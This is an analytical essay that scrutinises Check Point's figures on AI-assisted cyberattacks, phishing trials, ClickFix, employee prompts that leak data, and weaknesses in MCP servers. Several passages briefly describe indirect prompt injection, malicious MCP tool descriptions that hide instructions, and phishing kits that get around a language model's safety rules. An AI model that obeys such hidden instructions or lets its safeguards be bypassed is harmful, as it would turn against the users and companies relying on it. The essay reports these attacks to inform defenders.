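The security company ESET discovered PromptLock, a program containing prompts for a language model, which would write the harmful code while the program was running. ESET took it for the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use. It was actually a prototype by university researchers, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The prompts were evidence that the program used AI, but there was no crime. PromptLock also used an OpenAI model that runs on a local computer, so OpenAI would have had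 no account logs to search.

All of these methods require someone to investigate a particular case, which will happen for almost none of the attempts in Check Point's average.

### How widely attackers use AI

The cases show that attackers use AI, but not what share of attacks involve it. Investigators are more likely to find careless attackers, and AI providers can search only their own records. The number of AI-assisted attacks is therefore almost certainly higher than the number documented, by an unknown factor.

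AI assistance no longer seems unusual among the leading extortion groups. The Gentlemen and n0n, which ranked first and third in Check Point's list for October 2026, both used it. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and malware research, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 separate activity groups. Some may not be hackers, because people can misuse a chatbot in many other ways, but that many groups at one provider suggest that the espionage campaign was far from the only serious misuse.

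Documented autonomous attacks are much rarer and have hit few organizations. Finkelstein's description of "early signs" was fair in January 2026. JadePuffer has since strengthened the evidence that such attacks are possible, but it adds very few known victims.

### The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper

One attempt to put a percentage on attackers' AI use ended in embarrassment. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" gangs. Two of the four worked on cybersecurity at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells security products.

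The headline is about attacks, but the method classifies gangs. It counts every attack claimed by a gang classed as AI-enabled, whether or not AI played any part in that attack. A gang that used a chatbot to translate one ransom note would have added hundreds of attacks to the total. LockBit contributed 815, so reclassifying it would lower the result from 81% to 52%.

In the paper's tables, the 2,811 attacks are the sum of the 2024 figures for ten gangs, so the total leaves out every other gang. Eight of the ten carried out 2,272 of those attacks. The 80.83% is therefore the eight gangs' share of attacks by the ten, and the authors label all ten "AI-associated" elsewhere in the paper. Leak sites named about 4,760 to 5,180 victims in 2024, according to GuidePoint's and Check Point's counts. Even if the eight gangs had used AI in every attack, their attacks would make up 44 to 48% of those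 totals.

The evidence for the label was thin too. For four gangs with 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the table of AI-enabled groups cites only advisories from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) notes that none of these advisories mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite an article whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, which can't explain what the gang did in 2024. They also described WannaCry and NotPetya as "AI-powered", which confuses AI with automation.

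Security researchers noticed the paper in October 2025. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it presented, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Beaumont, who monitors many of those groups, said the claim was untrue. He also pointed out that the paper included Emotet, malware that he said had been gone for years, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025).

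Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, objected that the authors counted a gang's use of AI for any purpose and never explained how they had established it. He had tracked many of the gangs at work and said they did not use AI. He also said that some had disappeared before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out. The objection about these defunct gangs is hard to answer, because they can't have carried out attacks in the period the authors studied.

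MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Michael Siegel, a co-author, said that they were working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the paper's main points were the growing use of AI in ransomware attacks, the need to "find a way to measure it" and the steps companies can already take to prepare. He did not repeat the 80% figure, and the need to find a way to measure AI use implies that nobody yet had a reliable way to calculate such a figure.

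## Social engineering by email, web and phone

Phishing is one of the few kinds of attack in which researchers can measure what AI adds. They send AI-written emails to some volunteers and human-written emails to others, then compare the click rates.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person, on 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, which received arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails from an AI that gathered information about each target and wrote the message by itself, and 56% when a person helped the AI.

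The AI matched the experts but did not clearly beat them. With about 25 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between them. The gap between 12% and 54% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the control emails were not tailored to anyone, so the personal details may have mattered more than whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

A year later, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reported that AI-written phishing had compromised 11% of 108 senior volunteers, or about 12 people. The participants and emails differed from those in the first trial, so the lower rate doesn't mean AI had become less persuasive.

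Two papers from 2026 measured opinions instead of clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, one group rated emails that a language model had written using public social media data, and another rated real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Participants found the AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious. Personal detail again made a difference. Among the 35 AI-written emails, personalization was weak in seven of the ten rated most suspicious and in two of the ten rated least suspicious.

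That comparison probably makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. The real emails came from a collection of known phishing, which may be cruder than phishing that nobody has noticed. The people who rated the AI's emails also scored slightly lower on knowledge of phishing, 0.51 against 0.58.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined which workplace details make AI-written phishing believable. Participants saw messages based on four increasing amounts of information and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. They knew the messages were simulated, so the results show what they said they would do, and people are likely to be more careful in a survey about phishing than when busy at work. The paper describes earlier findings on how persuasive AI-written phishing is as mixed.

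Check Point Research's statement that AI makes social engineering more convincing therefore holds best when AI-written messages are compared with mass phishing. Compared with a skilled human writer, AI mainly saves labor, because a criminal can tailor emails to thousands of people without researching each one or knowing the victims' language.

### Campaigns that use several channels

Check Point says attackers now coordinate attacks across email, web pages, phone calls and collaboration platforms such as Microsoft Teams. Its *ZipLine Campaign* (2025) describes one such case, aimed mainly at American manufacturers and other companies important to supply chains.

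The attackers first wrote to a company through the public contact form on its website. An employee replied by email, so the first email came from the company. This made the attackers seem less like strangers to the employee and may have helped their emails get past the email filter. They kept up a professional exchange for weeks and often asked for a non-disclosure agreement. Then they sent a ZIP archive with malware that ran in the computer's memory, where tools that scan stored files can miss it. The malware connected to the attackers through the domain name system, or through web traffic if that failed, and carried out their commands.

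In a second wave, the attackers disguised their messages as internal assessments of how AI would affect the company. In its summary of the campaign, Check Point mentions AI only as the bait.

A campaign like ZipLine adds very little to the weekly average, because its weeks of polite email contain nothing to block and the archive sent at the end may produce only one detection. In the same week of August 2025, Check Point also described a campaign that used Google Classroom to send 115,000 phishing emails to 13,500 organizations. That campaign could have produced thousands of times as many detections as one ZipLine intrusion, with much less effort per target.

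Another method combines email with Teams. According to SANS (2026), a security training organization, the ransomware group Black Basta made it prominent in 2024. The attackers flood an employee's inbox to cause confusion, then offer technical help on Teams, when the employee is especially likely to welcome it. Some versions from late 2025 and 2026 skip the flood of emails.

Microsoft accounted for 33% of the brand impersonation that Check Point Research tracked in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23% in the previous quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals favor Microsoft over Apple and Google in brand phishing attacks* (2026). The researchers say attackers favor Microsoft because a stolen work login can give access to a company's email, files and collaboration tools, while logins for many other popular brands lead mainly to personal accounts.

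Phone calls are the least documented part of Check Point's claim. The company gives no number for phone impersonation in its press release or blog post. Its network and email products probably couldn't supply one, because firewalls and email filters can't detect a call to a help desk. Check Point did describe a large phone-based scam in February 2026, in which attackers abused legitimate online software services.

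AI may be changing phone fraud more than email fraud. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes criminal services whose AI voice agents talk to victims and obtain their one-time login codes. It also describes phishing kits that include a language model and a way around its safety rules. A service that phones many people at once with no human caller clearly depends on AI, whereas a fluent email might have been written without it. The existence of these services doesn't show how many companies receive such calls.

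Other security companies have measured growth in particular channels. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that its alerts about malicious activity linked to collaboration tools more than quadrupled in 12 months. KnowBe4, which sells security training, recorded 49% more phishing by calendar invitation in a year, according to ITPro's *The inbox is no longer the only frontline*. Both figures support the claim that social engineering has spread beyond email. They are weaker evidence of coordination, since different criminals could be behind the growth in each channel.

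### ClickFix and the 500% rise

A ClickFix attack shows visitors a fake error or verification page with instructions for solving the problem. Visitors who follow them copy text from the page and run it with a tool already on their computer, which typically downloads the malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025* (2025) explains that the trick exploits people's wish to fix a problem themselves without telling their IT team.

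Filters often have little to catch. There may be no email attachment to scan, and the web page may contain only text and a button. The user runs the instructions themselves, using a legitimate operating system tool. Security software can still block a known malicious page or the download that follows.

Recent examples hardly look like errors. In September 2026 someone registered a website that copied Apple's support pages and offered instructions for making a Mac faster, Help Net Security reported. Another site imitated Google Antigravity, a tool for developing software with AI agents, and hid a harmful instruction inside what looked like a normal installation command. A fake Docusign site offered an "update" that was actually a genuine product for managing computers remotely. Companies use that product legitimately, so there is less reason for a filter to block it.

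Check Point reported the 500% rise in ClickFix without giving a starting level or a period. Seven months earlier, ESET (2025) had reported a rise of "over 500%" in its own telemetry. ESET's exact figure is 517%, for December 2024 to May 2025 compared with the previous six months.

The match suggests that Check Point may have repeated ESET's result. If so, the figure doesn't come from Check Point's customers and doesn't cover the last seven months of 2025. But Check Point could also have measured a similar rise itself. The security company Proofpoint first observed the technique in March 2024, only about three months before ESET's starting period began, so almost any company that compared 2025 with 2024 would have found a very large increase.

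Unlike Check Point, ESET also published a share. ClickFix made up nearly 8% of all the attacks it blocked in the later period, second only to phishing. A 517% rise means that ESET blocked 6.17 times as many ClickFix attacks as before. If the number of other attacks it blocked had stayed the same, ClickFix would have grown from about 1.4% of the total to 8%, and the total would have risen by only about 7%. So a new technique can grow sixfold and still explain little of a 70% rise in attacks.

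Some of the growth may also reflect better detection, since security companies had to learn to recognize a technique that was only a few months old.

### The 46% of emails with attachments

Check Point wrote in a blog post that 46% of all emails with attachments were malicious. That is almost certainly wrong as worded, given Check Point's figures for October 2026, which @IT reported.

In October, one email in 128 was phishing, and 14% of the phishing emails had attachments, so phishing emails with attachments made up about 0.11% of all mail. If those were all the malicious attachments, 46% of attachments could be malicious only if about one email in 420 had an attachment. Offices send files far more often than that. If one email in ten has an attachment, 46% would mean that 4.6% of all mail carried a malicious one, about 42 times October's 0.11%.

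The 46% figure covers an earlier period, and Check Point may count some malicious attachments separately from phishing. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. October was not unusual, since IT Brief Australia reports that one email in 112 was phishing in August and that 14% of those phishing emails had attachments, the same share as in October.

The weekly attack average is just as hard to reconcile with the 46%. At that rate, an organization that received 2,310 harmless emails with attachments in a week would also have received 1,968 malicious ones. Attachments alone would then account for the whole average, leaving none of it for malicious links, scans or attacks on servers.

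Check Point's older figures are also far lower. Check Point's *PDF-Based Email Threats On the Rise*, from 2024, gives one malicious attachment in 246, or 0.4%. NDTV's *Hackers attacked Indian firms 2,444 per week in last 6 months* reported Check Point's figure of one email in 379 with a malicious file. Check Point would surely have announced a rise from 0.4% to 46% prominently, since that is more than a hundredfold.

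The most likely explanation is that the 46% has a different denominator. It could be the share of malicious attachments among those the products had already selected for closer inspection. Or someone may have reversed the phrase, and the original finding was that 46% of malicious emails had attachments. That would be well above the 14% for phishing in 2026, but it might include other kinds of malicious email. Check Point doesn't define the figure in the blog post, and Check Point Research leaves it out of the report's summary. Readers therefore can't use the 46% to estimate the risk from an ordinary attachment.

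The monthly phishing rates are more useful because their denominator, all email, is clear. One email in 128 was phishing in July 2026, one in 112 in August, one in 91 in September and one in 128 in October. Check Point's attack average also peaked in September, but in October it was still 9% higher than in July. Unless the total amount of email grew, phishing doesn't explain that 9% increase.

### Email worldwide, the web in India

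Check Point reports that 82% of malicious files in 2025 arrived by email and 18% through the web. These shares leave out most phishing, because a phishing email usually contains a link instead of a file. In October 2026, 79% of phishing emails had a malicious link.

Email accounted for 88% of malicious file deliveries in Check Point's report on 2023, as quoted in Sjouwerman (2024), *Emails Are Responsible for 88% of Malicious File Deliveries*. Check Point's *PDFguard AI engine against growing threats in PDFs* gives 68% for 2024, but refers to "malicious attacks" rather than files. The 82% for 2025 may therefore be a partial recovery or the result of a different definition.

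In India the proportions are reversed. The Sentinel (2026) reported in November that over 90% of the malicious files Check Point saw in India in the previous month came through the web. The table shows the web's share of malicious files in Check Point's figures for India and the world. The Indian figures for 2024 and 2026 each cover about a month.

| When | India | World |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported in January 2020 | 93% | 35% |
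| 2023 | – | 12% |
| 2024 | 37% (June) | about 32% |
| 2025 | – | 18% |
| Reported in May 2026 | 92% | – |
| Reported in November 2026 | over 90% | – |

A high share is not new in India. Lokmat Times' *Hackers target 1 Indian firm over 1,500 times a week* (2020) reported 93%, six years before Digital Terminal's *Check Point Warns of Escalating Cyberattacks Targeting India’s Digital Infrastructure* (2026) presented May's 92% as part of a shift in attackers' behavior, away from relying only on traditional phishing.

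June 2024 is the outlier. *India's health sector saw 6,935 cyberattacks per week in last 6 months* (Onmanorama, 2024) gave a split of 63% by email and 37% by web. The email share is almost the same as the 62% that Check Point gave for all malicious files in its 2024 post about PDFs. The Indian article may have repeated a worldwide figure, as the later report on India seems to have done with its average of 2,011 attacks a week.

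Part of India's difference from the world may be real, since the most common malware there in June 2024 was FakeUpdates, which criminals spread through websites that offer fake browser updates. The difference could also partly reflect which products customers buy. A gateway can detect a file that an employee downloads from a website, but detecting a file in a cloud mailbox usually requires a separate email product. If many of Check Point's Indian customers have only the gateway, the web's share will be high even if criminals send just as many malicious files by email.

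## Risks from companies' own use of AI

Check Point's press release listed risky prompts under a heading about AI-driven attacks, but most of these prompts come from employees doing their jobs. For example, an accountant who pastes a client's accounts into a chatbot and asks for a summary has written a high-risk prompt, even though no criminal is involved.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* defines high-risk prompts as those that share sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data with an outside AI service. According to the report, the biggest leaks "aren't the work of attackers at all" but a side effect of normal, approved use. In one demonstration it cites, a single ordinary question to ChatGPT, through a company-approved connection to Google Drive, could pull up more than 400 sensitive internal files in under a second.

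This is data exposure, meaning that sensitive information has reached a place where the wrong person might get it. It becomes a breach only if the wrong person does get it. That can happen through a mistake by the AI provider, as when the app Chat & Ask AI exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Check Point also argues that much of the information behind recent targeted attacks left companies through AI tools. It makes this argument on the page that introduces its product for monitoring employees' AI use, and the chapter on data leakage does not trace any attack to an employee's prompt.

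Attackers write some of the text that AI tools receive. In indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read. Check Point Research reported that detections of longer malicious instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. It lists these detections separately from high-risk prompts. They would have fitted better under a heading about attacks, although they don't show that the attacks were autonomous.

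### How Check Point classifies prompts

Check Point's Workforce AI Security product assesses prompts as employees submit them and can stop sensitive data before it reaches an outside service. Check Point says it looks for data such as passwords and other credentials, source code, customer data and confidential documents. This product is probably the source of the statistics, though the report credits them only to "Check Point data". If so, the software blocked some of the high-risk prompts before they reached an outside service.

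Check Point doesn't explain in the chapter how the software decides that a prompt is high-risk, or how often it is wrong. A made-up customer list that a programmer uses for testing could look just like a real one.

Check Point also has a milder category for prompts with potentially sensitive information. BusinessGhana reported that these made up 19% of prompts in October 2025, on top of the 2.3% that were high-risk. A year later they made up 12% of all prompts, according to @IT, while the high-risk share had grown to 2.9%. Employees may have become more careful with ordinary business information and less careful with secrets, or Check Point may have changed how it separates the two categories.

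The software can't detect all AI use. Many employees use personal AI accounts for work, and one study that Check Point Research cites found that this had exposed company data at about one in five organizations. Check Point's figures would probably not include a prompt typed on an employee's own phone.

### Figures that differ

The table starts with two rates that Check Point gave in January 2026 without saying which months they cover. Its other published rates follow in order of the period they cover. The last column is the share of organizations with at least one high-risk prompt.

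| Period | High-risk prompts | Share of prompts | Organizations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three months, press release | 1 in 41 | 2.4% | 89% |
| Three months, blog post | 1 in 48 | 2.1% | 90% |
| October 2025 | 1 in 44 | 2.3% | 87% |
| December 2025 | 1 in 27 | 3.7% | – |
| January 2026 | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | – |
| January to May 2026 | 1 in 29 | 3.45% | – |
| August 2026 | 1 in 43 | 2.3% | – |
| September 2026 | 1 in 39 | 2.5% | – |
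| October 2026 | 1 in 35 | 2.9% | 90% |

The press release and Check Point's blog post could both be right if they cover different three-month periods. Neither period is likely to include December 2025. The rate was one in 44 in October and one in 27 in December, so November's rate would have had to be about one in 74 for the three months to average one in 41.

The share of organizations adds little information to the share of prompts, although it sounds more alarming. One high-risk prompt is enough to put an organization in the 89%. If such prompts were spread evenly at one in 41, an organization whose staff sent only 100 prompts would have a 92% chance of at least one. Ten employees could easily send 1,500 in three months, so it is more surprising that 11% of organizations had none than that 89% had at least one. Perhaps those 11% hardly use AI, or high-risk prompts cluster in certain companies.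 In its monthly figures, Check Point also limits the percentage to organizations that use generative AI regularly, a condition the press release omits.

Check Point Research also says that risky prompts "increased by 97% in 2025", but it doesn't give a starting level. If the figure refers to the share of prompts that were risky, that share would have risen from about one in 53 to December's one in 27, which is plausible. If it refers to the number of risky prompts, growing use of AI could account for much of the increase even if employees were no less careful than before.

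In July 2026 Check Point Research reported that the high-risk share had doubled from 2% to 4%, and concluded that organizations had reached "a new, higher baseline". The report says the doubling happened "in a year", but its data covers only the eight months from October 2025 to May 2026. Rounding also makes the increase look larger than it was. October's share was 2.3%, and a rise from there to anything that rounds to 4% would be an increase of 54 to 98%, which is less than a doubling. By August the rate was one in 43, or 2.3%, almost the same as the previous October, so the higher baseline did not last. The rate then rose for two months, and October 2026 was about 26% above October 2025.

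Changes within industries and regions cast more doubt on these comparisons. Information technology had the lowest rate of the ten industries that Check Point Research listed for January to May 2026, at one prompt in 153, or 0.65%. In October its rate was above the world average of 2.9%, so it had more than quadrupled while the world average fell. Europe went from the highest rate of any region to outside the top three. Workers across a whole industry are unlikely to have become four times as careless in five months. A change in which customers Check Point observes, or in how its software classifies prompts, is a better explanation.

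@IT reported that the average user sent 91 prompts in October 2026. At a rate of 2.9%, that is about 2.6 high-risk prompts per user. None of these is a confirmed leak, and a few people who handle contracts or payrolls all day could have sent most of them.

The rate of high-risk prompts can mislead on its own. In December 2025 the average user sent 56 prompts, about 2.1 of them high-risk. By October the rate had fallen by almost a quarter, but the number of high-risk prompts per user had risen by about a quarter because people were sending many more prompts.

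### What an MCP server does

An MCP server connects an AI application to outside tools or data. It first gives the application a list of tools, such as one for looking up a customer, with a plain-language description of each. The model uses these descriptions to choose a tool, the application sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result for the model to read. Some servers run on the user's computer, while others accept requests over the internet.

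The simplest weakness is a server that requires no login. Anyone who finds one can list its tools and use them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that a company meant only for internal use. It let anyone who could connect query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

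*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that other servers pass requests to a database or an operating system without checking them, so an attacker can write a request that makes the server do something its owner never intended. It also reports servers that fetch web addresses at a stranger's request, which an outsider can use to reach internal systems closed to the public.

A malicious server can also deceive the model by hiding instructions in tool descriptions, which the model treats as trustworthy. A server that was safe when a company installed it can change later. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found 370 servers in the official public MCP registry that had kept their names but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

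### Lakera's 40% and independent audits

Check Point's subsidiary Lakera reviewed roughly 10,000 MCP servers and reported weaknesses in 40% of them. The press release, the blog post and the research summary do not explain how Lakera chose the servers, whether anyone was using them or what it counted as a weakness. The full report may explain this.

Check Point also refers to "weaknesses" in the press release but "vulnerabilities" in the blog post, a term that usually means flaws an attacker can exploit. A public server that provides weather forecasts without a login might fail a security checklist, but an attacker would gain nothing from it. In the blog post, Check Point cites the review directly after stating that AI infrastructure is "being actively targeted", but a review of servers can only find openings for attackers, not show that anyone has used them.

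Independent audits have produced widely varying percentages, depending on what they counted. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a flaw, and cites an earlier study of this kind by Hasan and colleagues (2025). Zhou and colleagues contacted live servers over the internet, as did Padilla. Several of their results concern OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and give an application limited access to their accounts.

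| Audit | What it examined | What it counted | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lakera | About 10,000 servers | "Weaknesses" | 40% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Code of 1,899 open-source servers | General vulnerabilities | 7.2% |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers | Any finding | 15.2% |
| Kraishan | The same code | Serious findings, corrected for false alarms | about 7.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | No login of any kind | 40.55% |
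| Zhou and colleagues | 119 live servers with OAuth | At least one login flaw | 100% |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | No OAuth | 91.8% |

The 40.55% measures only one kind of weakness on one kind of server, so its closeness to Lakera's figure is probably a coincidence. Padilla's 91.8% is much higher, but it includes servers that require a key or password instead of OAuth. In one of Padilla's scans, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone use their tools without credentials. Padilla's live tests led to 68 reportable vulnerabilities, about one for every six servers tested.

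False alarms could explain much of the gap between Lakera's 40% and the lower figures. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 165, or 56%. The scanner's accuracy varied widely by type of weakness. It was right about 30 of 42 servers that it flagged for exposing tools without a login, but only 7 of 42 that it flagged for passing on dangerous commands. After correcting for false alarms in each type separately, Kraishan lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

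AI reviewers have the same problem. *Hunt Them All*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes how one AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers' code and a second removed the obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. A third agent, built on a different model, checked a random 2,287 of those and confirmed only 438, or 19%, before people reviewed them. If only 19% of the servers that Lakera flagged had a weakness, its 40% would fall to about 8%, close to Kraishan's result. This comparison is rough, since Trend Micro's percentage is of flaws and not of servers, and Lakera may have checked its findings more carefully.

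The 40% figure could also result from which servers were chosen, even if there were no false alarms. Kraishan's scanner flagged serious weaknesses in 44% of servers that offered an outdated type of remote connection, compared with 9% of those that offered no remote connection. The same scanner would therefore flag a much larger share of servers in a sample with many old remote servers than in the registry as a whole.

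The risk also depends on whether anyone uses the servers. Guo, Hao and colleagues, in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), classed more than half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of little value. In Kraishan's data, the median server had one star, which is a user's bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub, and about half had none. Padilla found 464 live servers in one scan, and 193 of them were gone three days later. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of servers without a login. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, and the one with the customer records was the exception.

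A percentage of all servers counts an abandoned experiment the same as a server that thousands of companies rely on. Popular servers are only somewhat safer. In Kraishan's data, the scanner flagged 7.5% of the most popular tenth for serious weaknesses, compared with 11.1% of all servers.

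## Whether AI explains the rise

Check Point does not set out a causal argument in its press release, but readers who conclude that AI explains the 70% are probably reasoning like this:

1. Attempted attacks per organization rose 70% between 2023 and 2025.
2. Attackers' use of AI grew over the same years.
3. AI raises the number of attempts that security products count, and not only the quality of those attempts.
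4. Other causes do not account for the rise.

So AI is a substantial cause of the rise.

The conclusion that AI explains the rise depends on every step of the argument. For example, if AI made attacks more convincing but not more numerous, Check Point's average would stay the same even if every criminal used it.

The 70% rise has the strongest supporting data, although changes in Check Point's customers or products could account for part of it. However, Check Point's average rose in all five regions during 2024 and never returned to its old level. Attackers probably became more active, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much.

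### Timing

Attackers' use of AI clearly grew. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it almost certain that attackers were already using AI to research victims, look for software flaws, deceive people, write basic malware and process stolen data.

Many other things also grew in those years, and the timing doesn't fit AI especially well. If AI use drove Check Point's average, the average should have kept climbing as AI use spread. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the average barely changed in 2023 and fell in the second half of that year. About 85% of the increase to 2025 had happened by October 2024. The average grew slowly in 2025, even though AI tools improved and spies used Claude to run most of a hacking campaign that year.

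Check Point's best reply is that criminals could use a chatbot to write and translate phishing emails well before anyone documented an autonomous attack, and a method can spread quickly once somebody builds it into a kit that others rent. Check Point also named AI as a cause in mid-2024, while the jump was happening, so it didn't invent the explanation afterward.

In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume" of attacks over the next two years. In its annual review at the end of that year, the NCSC (2024) described criminals as already using AI for that purpose. The correct forecast is some evidence that AI contributed to the rise, but it did not include the size of the increase, and Check Point's average had been rising before AI could have had much effect.

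If AI-written phishing caused the jump, phishing should have grown faster than other kinds of attack in 2024. Check Point's post on the second quarter of that year doesn't break down the attempts by type, so readers can't check whether it did.

### Whether AI raises the number of attempts

AI agents can work on many targets at once. ITPro's "AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had" cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, a China-linked group, used agents to support attacks on more than 200 organizations in 11 days.

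Even a campaign like that would hardly affect Check Point's average. If the average covers 100,000 organizations, an increase of 810 attacks per organization means 81 million more attempts every week. If all 200 of Vapor Panda's targets were Check Point customers and each logged 1,000 extra attempts in a week, the world average would rise by two. AI can explain much of the increase only if it has spread through routine, high-volume crime, which investigators rarely examine.

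In routine crime, however, sending another thousand emails or scanning another thousand addresses already cost almost nothing. AI mainly makes it cheaper to tailor a message to its target, which could raise or lower the number of attacks. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, 12% of people clicked on untailored phishing emails and 54% on tailored ones written by AI. At those rates, a criminal who wants 54 clicks needs to send 100 tailored emails instead of 450 untailored ones, a 78% drop. But because each email now earns more, some criminals may send more of them.

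Better targeting can also lower the count if it leads attackers to avoid well-defended organizations, where most of their attempts would fail and be logged. The NCSC expects skilled attackers to use AI to avoid detection as well as to increase the scale of their attacks, and undetected attempts aren't counted.

AI may also add attempted attacks that cannot work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes a review of public "proofs of concept", which are programs that demonstrate how to attack a software flaw, by VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws. By mid-August its researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 programs and write-ups, about 40% faster than in 2025. AI was driving up the volume, but fake programs were common, and many of the code collections the team rejected contained no attack code. An attacker who runs a fake program will fail, though a security product might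 still log the traffic as an attack.

Check Point could answer that these are details and that AI still increases attacks overall. The NCSC's 2025 assessment supports this, judging it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027. That judgment seems right, but it covers intrusions rather than blocked attempts, and the NCSC did not estimate the size of the effect.

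### What Check Point blamed before

Check Point did not cite AI as a cause of an earlier increase. When Check Point Research announced a 38% rise for 2022, it pointed to the war in Ukraine and to smaller, more agile gangs that exploited tools used for hybrid work.

| Period | Rise in the average | Causes Check Point named |
|---|---:|---|
| 2022 | 38% | War in Ukraine, agile gangs, hybrid work, cloud migration, a shortage of skilled staff |
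| April to June 2024 | 30% | Digital transformation, AI and machine learning, profits from ransomware and phishing, geopolitical tension, weak supply chains, interest in education |
| 2023 to 2025 | 70% | Automation and AI |
| October 2026 | 32% | Automation and AI, and in Africa also digital growth without enough security |

The 2022 rise was about twice the 18% rise of 2025, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022. Attempts can evidently grow by more than a third in a year without much help from generative AI.

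Check Point's explanation also became simpler over time. The 70% increase includes the jump in 2024, which Check Point Research attributed at the time to half a dozen causes. In its January 2026 press release, Check Point credited the whole increase to automation and AI, without explaining why it had left out the other causes.

None of the older explanations accounts for the 2024 jump very well either. The war in Ukraine continued through 2023, when the average barely moved. The war in Gaza began in October 2023, and that quarter had the lowest average in Check Point's figures for 2023 to 2025. Wars can raise attacks on the countries involved, but they are a poor explanation for a worldwide jump in spring 2024.

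The profit motive doesn't explain the timing any better, since traceable ransom payments fell between 2023 and 2025. Attacks through suppliers probably raise the number of breaches more than the number of attempts, because one successful intrusion can give attackers access to many companies.

Digital transformation, the move of more work onto computers and online services, is a more promising explanation, because organizations with more systems may log more attempts. In November 2026, Check Point's Ian van Rensburg gave this explanation for the high numbers in Africa, according to IT-Online. In the year to October, the average rose 140% in Nigeria, 88% in Angola, 46% in Kenya and 17% in South Africa. Criminals can use the same AI tools against all four countries, so something local must explain most of the differences. It could be digital growth, or a small or changing group of customers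 in each country. But organizations usually add systems gradually, which fits a slow climb better than the 2024 jump.

Check Point Research also attributed part of the 2024 rise to hackers' interest in schools and universities. Education organizations averaged 3,341 attacks a week, up 53%, or about 1,157, from a year earlier. The average for all organizations grew by 378. If one customer in ten was in education, the sector would account for about 31% of the overall increase. Check Point doesn't give education's share of its customers, so the contribution could be much smaller or larger.

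### Automation, detection and new customers

Ordinary automation is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI, because the two look alike in a firewall's log. Check Point could reasonably reply that some of the new automation may exist only because AI helped people who could not program, which would make AI a cause even of attacks that don't use it. But criminals could already buy or rent such tools. To measure AI's effect, a researcher would need to know how many attempts would not have happened without it, and nobody has produced that number.

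Better detection could also have raised the average, but it would have had to improve a great deal to explain the whole rise. If attackers made the same number of attempts in both years, detections could rise 70% only if Check Point's products caught at most 59% of attempts in 2023, since 100 divided by 59 is about 1.7. A smaller improvement is more plausible, such as from 80% to 90%, which would raise the count by 12.5%.

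Changes in Check Point's customer base or in how its products log repeated attacks could also have contributed to the rise. Until Check Point rules these out, the claim that other causes do not account for it is an assumption.

AI's share of the rise can also be ambiguous when several causes combine, even if the size of each effect is known exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that growth in customers' systems raised attempts by 20%, better detection raised the count by 20%, and AI raised it by 18%. Together, these effects would raise the count by 70% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.18 ≈ 1.70). AI alone would have raised it by 18%, about a quarter of the total rise. But without AI the rise would have been 44%, so AI could also be credited with the remaining 26 percentage points, more than a third of the total.

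### The faster rise from June 2026

The best evidence that AI explains the rise comes from after the period Check Point's report covers. ITWeb's *SA records over 2 000 weekly cyber attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point's June average was 10% above May's and 17% above that of June 2025. Gibson's *August cyberthreats surge as ransomware nearly doubles* (2026) reports a year-on-year increase of 22% in August. The increase reached 48% in September.

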